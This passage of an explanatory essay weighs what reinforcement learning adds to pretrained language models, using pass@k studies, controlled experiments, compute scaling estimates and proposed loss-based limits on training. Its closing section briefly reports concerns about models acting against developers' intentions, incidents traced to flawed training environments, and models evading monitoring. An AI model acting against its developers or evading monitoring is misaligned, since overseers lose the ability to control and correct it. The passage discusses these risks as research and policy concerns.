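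But this limit can move during training. The formula treats answers as separate entries in a list, whereas an actual update changes parameters that affect the model's answers to every question. Practice on easier problems may also raise the success rate on a harder one from one in a million to one in a hundred, and then the model starts to solve the harder problem during training.

The formula also assumes a fixed starting model that training must stay close to. When training R1-Zero, DeepSeek replaced that reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 updates, so R1-Zero could keep moving away from its base. If each 400-update stage raised the odds of a particular answer tenfold, six stages would raise them from one in a million to about even. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly accepts that training can't reach an output with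 a probability of exactly zero, but says that how much this matters depends on the base model, the task and the length of training.

### Problems the base model never solved

ProRL, a project at the chip company NVIDIA, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, with several measures to keep its answers varied. It reported that this expanded what the model could do. Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's developers, then compared the model with the one it was trained from on each of 3,404 questions, giving both up to 16,384 tries on the hardest puzzles.

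The second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved, and lost 175 that it had solved at least once. Only nine of the 48 were in mathematics. Some of the gains and losses must be due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 8,192 tries on average has only about a 63% chance of solving it in a test of that length, so even the same model tested twice would seem to gain some problems and lose others. But chance doesn't explain why losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one.

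The results for whole groups of puzzles are firmer. On three of them, the first version of ProRL still led the starting model at the largest number of tries. One was graph colouring, where the model must colour 20 points so that no two linked points match. On another set of graph-colouring problems, ProRL solved 96% on the first try and the starting model only 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 tries. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% on the first try and the starting model 4%, but after 1,024 tries ProRL had solved 30% and the starting model 40%. The same training run thus expanded the range of problems the model could solve on some puzzles and narrowed it on others.

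A fall in overall pass@k can hide real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examined only the problems a base model had failed 256 times in a row, and found that a substantial share became solvable during training. It attributes the overall decline to too much training on problems the model already solves.

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can create an ability comes from a new kind of puzzle. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured symbols on a tape. The original solutions existed only as pictures on old websites. The researchers invented a text-based programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the language or the puzzles in pretraining. In one family of puzzles,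 the program had to accept every tape that contained a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 tries each. After training on 742 other puzzles of the same kind, it solved all 100. The 12,800 failures before training mean that its average chance of success per try was probably below one in 4,000, though not necessarily zero.

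Ordinary RLVR failed on this task because no program ever passed all its tests, so every answer got the same reward. Sun and colleagues began by rewarding the share of tests that a program passed. Performance improved for about 100 updates and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. They then switched back to rewarding only programs that passed every test. Each update used 768 programs, so the first successes would have been many updates apart. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

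It is hard to call this elicitation in any practical sense, since asking the original model a few hundred times would not have produced the solutions. But the model already knew how to program and follow rules about symbols, so it may have learned to combine old skills in a new way. Training also had limits in a separate task involving programs that simulate bouncing balls. Trained models handled harder versions and some new combinations of familiar features, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

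### When training adds something new

To find out what makes the difference, researchers need to know exactly what a model saw in pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled this by pretraining models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations to solve. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

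On problems of two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found for mathematics and code. When the models trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, pass@128 rose on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, by as much as 42 points. Training directly on problems of 17 to 20 operations worked less well because the base model almost never solved them.

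Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new abilities only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems lie at the "edge of competence", where the model usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

The second condition follows partly from how the updates work. A group of 16 answers is useful only if it contains both right and wrong ones. If the model succeeds on 5% of tries, 56% of groups are mixed in this way. If it succeeds on one try in 20,000, fewer than one group in a thousand is mixed, and if it succeeds on 99% of tries, about 15% are. Developers therefore have to keep giving a model harder problems as it improves.

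The base model also needs the basic skills. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often the pretraining text included a second setting for the word problems, such as a school instead of a zoo. That setting appeared only in the simplest problems, which had two operations. Later reinforcement learning failed to teach the models to solve problems in that setting when it made up 0.1% of the text or less, but when it made up 1%, they learned to solve problems there with up to 20 operations.

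In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) asked whether having the separate skills is enough. The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. The test problems chained two to four operations and used both kinds. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model given different preparation before the same reinforcement learning.

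| Preparation | Pass@1 before → after | Pass@64 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

In the second row, the model performed each operation perfectly but never combined them, so reinforcement learning had no successes to reward. A hundred examples of combinations were enough to produce some successes, and reinforcement learning then greatly increased both pass@1 and pass@64. In the last row, the model could already solve most of the problems, so most of the gain was in reliability.

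One of the three models in the study, Gemma 3 1B, seemed to be an exception. It had learned the operations separately and solved none of the test problems in 64 tries each, but after reinforcement learning it averaged 48% on a single try. Qu checked the training records and found that, before reinforcement learning began, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries each. Those rare successes were apparently enough to start the learning. In *Manufactoria*, partial credit produced the first successes, as Qu's combined examples did.

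These experiments reconcile most of the conflicting results. Yue and colleagues mainly tested mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, and found that reinforcement learning added little beyond greater reliability. ProRL made most of its gains on unusual puzzles, and *Manufactoria* was entirely new. But the amount of pretraining on a subject doesn't by itself determine what reinforcement learning adds, since Qu's second row shows that a model can have all the skills and plenty of room to improve and still learn nothing.

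### From small models to frontier models

None of these experiments used a frontier model. Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the two controlled studies used models with less than 2 billion. The leading companies mostly don't release their base models, so outsiders can't give a base model thousands of tries at a problem and compare it with the finished system.

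Reinforcement learning should need some successes at any model size, because of how its updates are calculated. But a larger base model solves more hard problems, so reinforcement learning has more successes to learn from. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* recounts a comparison from DeepSeek's first report. A 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size trained to imitate R1's reasoning reached 72.6%. R1-Zero, which started from a much larger base model, reached 71.0% by reinforcement learning alone. Studies of small models may therefore understate what reinforcement learning can do for large ones.

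Short training probably biases the evidence in the same direction. The model in the table from Yue and colleagues received 450 updates on 2,000 problems, while R1-Zero received 10,400 updates. Du and colleagues found that formatting changed first and that accuracy improved more slowly. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would take a model beyond what its base model can do. They suggest that multi-step tasks with feedback along the way might produce experience that single answers can't.

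However, strong base models leave less to gain on standard tests. Wu and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, two models with 14 billion parameters solved only 8 and 16 problems that their base models could not, and each failed 23 that its base model could solve. The gains were small because the base models already solved most of the other problems. For a frontier model, informative tests would use problems that its base model fails in thousands of attempts.

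OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o but predicted code only about as well, which shows how much post-training can achieve at the frontier. The comparison doesn't establish whether GPT-4o could have matched o3 if given a thousand tries at each problem.

For long tasks, whether reinforcement learning creates an ability or brings out an existing one depends on what counts as the task. Suppose a job takes 200 steps, one mistake ruins it, and a base model gets each step right 95% of the time. The model will finish the job about once in 28,500 tries, so it would almost certainly fail every try in a test of 256. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate on each step to 99.9%, the model will finish 82% of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but for someone who needs the whole job done, the model has gained a new ability.

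## What each kind of training contributes and at what price

Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training by comparing models that match on pretraining but differ in what came afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 allow this comparison because they had almost the same loss on OpenAI's held-out code. The table gives the figures in Kaplan's December 2026 post, as oaoage reports them.

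| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The scores are on AECI, Anthropic's in-house counterpart to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one number. They roughly match Epoch AI's own scores for these models, which are 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3.

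On Epoch AI's scale, OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. The 22-point gap is therefore about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate.

GPT-4.5 predicted code better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, though some of that gain may have come from better post-training, which OpenAI had another nine months to improve. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The largest increase came with 3.7, Anthropic's first model to reason at length.

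These figures fit Mowshowitz's view that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. That pattern ended when loss fell in 2026. From GPT-5.3 on, OpenAI's base models and post-training improved together, so comparing two recent models no longer shows how much each contributed. Separating their effects now requires statistical analysis of a larger set of models.

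### What improves when the loss stays the same

Ivanov made such a comparison in November 2026 with open models, whose base versions anyone can test. It covered every reasoning model that had both an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too big for the machine. That left 19 models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text from after all the models' knowledge cutoffs, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted the formula

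ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

Here b is the effect of a lower loss among models released at the same time, and c is the yearly gain among models whose base versions predict text equally well. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

The estimate of c is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two finished models were built on base models with the same loss, one released in July 2026 should score about 10 points higher than one released in January 2025. Over the same period, the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%, so at a fixed loss, open models improved about half as fast as the best open models.

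The date term captures everything that improved over those 18 months and doesn't appear in the loss, so the 52% can't all be credited to human feedback. It also includes the effects of better example answers, RLVR, AI feedback, other preference training and longer reasoning at the time of use. A model trained without human comparisons would add to it just as much as one trained on millions. The regression can't divide the 6.9 points among these causes, but developers' published training recipes suggest that human comparisons account for a small part. DeepSeek, for example, used preference-based rewards only briefly when training R1.

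The other 48% isn't an exact measure of pretraining's share either. Ivanov divided an average over 19 models by the trend of the best ones. Newer models also tend to have lower losses, so the effects of loss and date are hard to separate in such a small sample. Restricting the data to one developer's models changed the estimate more than other changes did, though the estimate stayed within the error bars. Some of the fall in loss may also come from reinforcement learning, through training text written by reasoning models.

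The sample also leaves out the large gain from models like GPT-4o to models like o1, because all 19 models already reasoned before answering. Post-training's share of the gains since 2023 was probably higher than half, at least at OpenAI.

### When each company sped up

If large-scale reinforcement learning causes a one-time increase in the speed of progress, companies that adopted it at different times should have sped up at different times. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist looked for this pattern in the ECI scores in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. The slope of the overall frontier roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, but OpenAI was the only company whose own slope changed this way. OpenAI pulled ahead, so for a while the industry's trend was nearly the same as OpenAI's.

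Anthropic's trend steepened in late 2025 rather than in 2024, also quite suddenly and by a factor of about two. Each company's slope has doubled only once. If reasoning models had caused one acceleration and something else had caused another, one might expect to see both in the same company's trend. nostalgebraist therefore asks why the later break shouldn't be the same speed-up from large-scale reasoning training, reaching Anthropic a year after it reached OpenAI.

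METR gives a different explanation in a report on Anthropic, summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.) METR estimates that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Nobody had proposed that explanation for OpenAI's break in 2024, when coding agents were much weaker.

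nostalgebraist's account has the advantage of explaining both breaks with one cause, but the data are sparse, as nostalgebraist admits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also awkward for it. That model came out in February 2025, months before Anthropic's trend steepened, so the account needs the scale of the training to matter more than its introduction. The two explanations can both be partly right, since AI agents can write the tasks and tests that reinforcement learning needs. Anthropic could narrow the question by comparing its models at equal loss before and after the break, which would at least show how much of the speed-up came after pretraining.

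### How much a graded attempt can teach

Reinforcement learning gets very little information out of each attempt. Suppose a model works on a programming task and a program then reports only whether the result passed. If the model had a probability p of passing, the report carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. At a 10% chance of success this comes to 0.47 bits. It can never exceed 1 bit, which it reaches at 50%, and it falls to 0.01 bits if the model passes once in a thousand tries. These are upper limits on what the model can learn from the result, and they don't depend on whether the attempt took 100 tokens or 100,000. Partial credit helps, but not by much. A score from 0 to 10 carries at most about 3.5 bits.

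Pretraining text carries far more information per token than pass-or-fail results do. A loss of 0.9 nats on code, typical of OpenAI's models before 2026, is about 1.3 bits per token, so 10,000 tokens of code carry around 13,000 bits. A single pass-or-fail result after 10,000 tokens, with a 10% chance of success, carries less than 1/27,000 as much information.

Reinforcement learning also takes more compute per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts ten operations per parameter for each token instead of the usual six: two to generate the token, two to compare it with a reference model and six to update the parameters.

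But some bits are more useful than others. Many of the bits in pretraining concern only choices of wording, while a pass-or-fail result shows whether the model's own work achieved what the developer wants. In principle, ten useful bits are enough to pick the best of 1,024 ways of approaching a problem.

Training on 5.3 million grades raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME contest about fivefold. At one bit each, those grades carried at most 0.7 megabytes of information, the same amount as four million tokens of code. Adding that many tokens to a typical pretraining set would enlarge it by less than a millionth and make no noticeable difference.

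That exchange works only when the base model already has most of what the task requires. A model with no information about which of 500 years a university was founded in would need about 250 guesses, on average, before a grader marked one correct. A sentence of text supplies the same fact at once. Reinforcement learning is therefore an inefficient way to teach facts, though it can be a very efficient way to change how a model works.

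### What more reinforcement learning costs

Even if early gains from reinforcement learning take little compute, later ones may take more. In October 2025 Toby Ord estimated how fast the compute required was rising, mainly from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised o1's AIME score from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model reason for a hundred times longer raised it from about 20% to 80%.

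Both charts show nearly straight lines when computing is plotted on a logarithmic scale, but the line for reinforcement learning is half as steep as the other. At that slope, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. To compare this with pretraining, Ord used earlier estimates that 100 times more pretraining improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more computing at the time of use.

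| Gain to match | Extra reinforcement learning needed, by Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Reasoning for 3 times as long | 10 times |
| Reasoning for 100 times as long | 10,000 times |
| 100 times more pretraining, about the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 1,000,000 times |

Companies could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises total computing from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining amount. In its o3 announcement, OpenAI said it had raised training compute by another order of magnitude and still saw gains. But once reinforcement learning uses as much computing as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total 5.5-fold, from 2 to 11 times the pretraining amount. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the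 company had already reached this point. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap jump at other companies.

Ord also argued that training was not the main cost of the first reasoning models. Most of their improvement came from using much longer chains of reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example, and reinforcement learning mattered largely because it taught them to use that length well. Training is a one-off cost, but the company pays for longer reasoning every time someone asks a question. Part of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 likewise came from longer reasoning, which makes every answer more expensive.

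The bottom row of the table is the least certain, because it multiplies several rough estimates and most of the evidence concerns one mathematics contest. The slopes measure the gain from more of the same training. Better tasks, graders and algorithms can increase that gain without additional training, as better text does in pretraining.

Progress since October 2025 suggests that developers found such improvements. Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 while training most of its models with under 10²⁶ operations each, according to McCandlish, as quoted by 机器之心. Gains that depended on scaling up the old kind of reinforcement learning by a factor of thousands would have been hard to achieve with that much compute. This weakens the forecast that gains that take little compute were nearly over, though it doesn't refute Ord's slopes.

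### Dividing a budget between the two

A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so it matters how the amount of one affects the return on the other. Ord compares the two as alternatives, but Shen and colleagues measured this effect in chess, where it was practical to train the same kinds of model many times.

Researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the chess website Lichess, written as sequences of moves. The models learned only to predict the next move. The researchers then fine-tuned them to write out several possible continuations of a position before choosing one, much as a language model reasons in words before answering. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, giving a model 1 point if it found every move in the solution and 0 if it made any mistake.

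From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they derived the formula

score = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

The score is the share of puzzles solved on the first try. L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens and C the amount of computing used for reinforcement learning. C₀ is a fixed reference amount of 10²⁰ operations. The function f gives the score of a model with loss L when C equals C₀, and g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in C.

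As an invented example, suppose model A scores 50% with the reference amount of reinforcement learning (f) and 8 points less (g), or 42%, with a tenth of that amount. Model B has trained on more games, which lowers its loss and raises f to 60% and g to 10 points. B would reach 50% with a tenth of the reinforcement learning that A needs.

In the experiments, ranking models by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by their scores after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99, and the match became closer as reinforcement learning increased. Models pretrained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and this gain grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. These results support Pachocki's view that other methods mostly make use of what models learn from prediction.

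Even so, the best share of computing for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, it rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. When Shen and colleagues also used their formula to choose the best model size, the share rose from about 20% for 50-million-parameter models to 28% for 680-million-parameter ones. The formula suggests that this happens because each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds the same number of points, while each tenfold increase in pretraining lowers the loss by less than the one before. At small budgets, the model is too weak for reinforcement learning to do much, but once pretraining has made it strong enough, a further tenfold increase in pretraining helps less.

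Reinforcement learning helps less if the developer cares about range more than reliability. When Shen and colleagues gave the models 16 tries at each puzzle, reinforcement learning hardly raised the share solved at least once, except in the smallest models, and using the same computing for pretraining often worked better. On hard puzzles, it raised the probability of some correct moves that had started below 5%, but also of wrong moves that the model already preferred.

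Researchers found the same pattern in a smaller experiment with text. They pretrained a language model with a billion parameters on mathematical text, saved 14 versions at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens, and trained each version with reinforcement learning on math problems. Versions with more pretraining reached higher scores and improved faster.

Developers of large language models shouldn't rely on the exact percentages. Chess has exact grading and needs no knowledge of the world, and the extrapolation went only up to 10²¹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of McCandlish's figure. The formula must also fail eventually, because it adds the same gain for every tenfold increase and no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles. The direction does match what companies are doing, if SemiAnalysis is right that post-training will take more than half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined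 computing by the end of 2026.

### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Developers can start reinforcement learning before pretraining is finished. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to versions saved along the way. This worked very early in pretraining, and it often matched the usual sequence of imitation followed by reinforcement learning. On harder problems, including suitable text in pretraining helped reinforcement learning more than making the model larger.

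The order of training also affected what the model lost. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model widened the range of its answers, and the narrowing that other researchers report appeared only when imitation came first. The model's general abilities hardly changed under reinforcement learning but got worse after imitation. The best results came from applying each method separately and averaging the resulting models.

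Bansal and colleagues showed that early reinforcement learning can work. This seems to conflict with the chess experiments, where starting it too early gave limited gains, but Shen and colleagues were asking whether the same computing would have helped more if used for pretraining.

Other methods apply reinforcement learning to prediction itself. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model reasons about which token comes next and earns a reward if it predicts correctly. The method needs neither human judges nor a collection of solved problems, because the correct answers are already in the text. Next-token accuracy kept rising with more computing, and the model was a better starting point for further reinforcement learning. *RLP* (2025) similarly has a model write a thought before the next token, and rewards the thought for making the actual text more probable.

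These methods use a lot of compute per token. If the model writes eight thoughts of 100 tokens each for every token it predicts, and each written token takes ten operations per parameter, training takes over a thousand times as much compute as ordinary pretraining on the same text. That much compute may be worthwhile for predicting a step in a proof, but it is almost certainly wasted on predicting a word like "the". The *RLP* experiments used between 170 million and 10 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions in a full pretraining run.

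Mid-training is a cheaper way to connect the stages. It continues next-token prediction on a smaller amount of high-quality text chosen for the coming tasks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes OctoThinker, a project that used mid-training on Llama models, which had responded poorly to reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the Llama models matched the Qwen models in mathematical reasoning. Some apparent limits of reinforcement learning can therefore come from gaps in the earlier training text.

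Reward-based prediction is reinforcement learning, but it rewards a model for predicting what people wrote rather than for giving answers they prefer. A model trained this way may learn more from each page, but it is still limited to what the page contains, so this training can't replace feedback about which answers are good.

### What a limit on loss would encourage

Because the two kinds of training can partly substitute for each other, restricting one makes the other more attractive. This matters for Pachocki's proposed limits, which companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared limits but objected to basing them on loss, which doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that a loss-based limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

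Ivanov's regression gives a rough estimate that, if the open-model results applied to the leading companies, a limit holding loss fixed would at most halve the speed of progress, with an interval of 35% to 75% of the current speed. The limit could slow progress less if companies learned to raise their measured loss without weakening their models. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite loss on ordinary text but could be as capable as any other.

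Kaplan is also concerned that a company that had reached the limit would have good reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and graders that a model practises on) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns in its post that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Kaplan therefore wants companies to track loss along with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.
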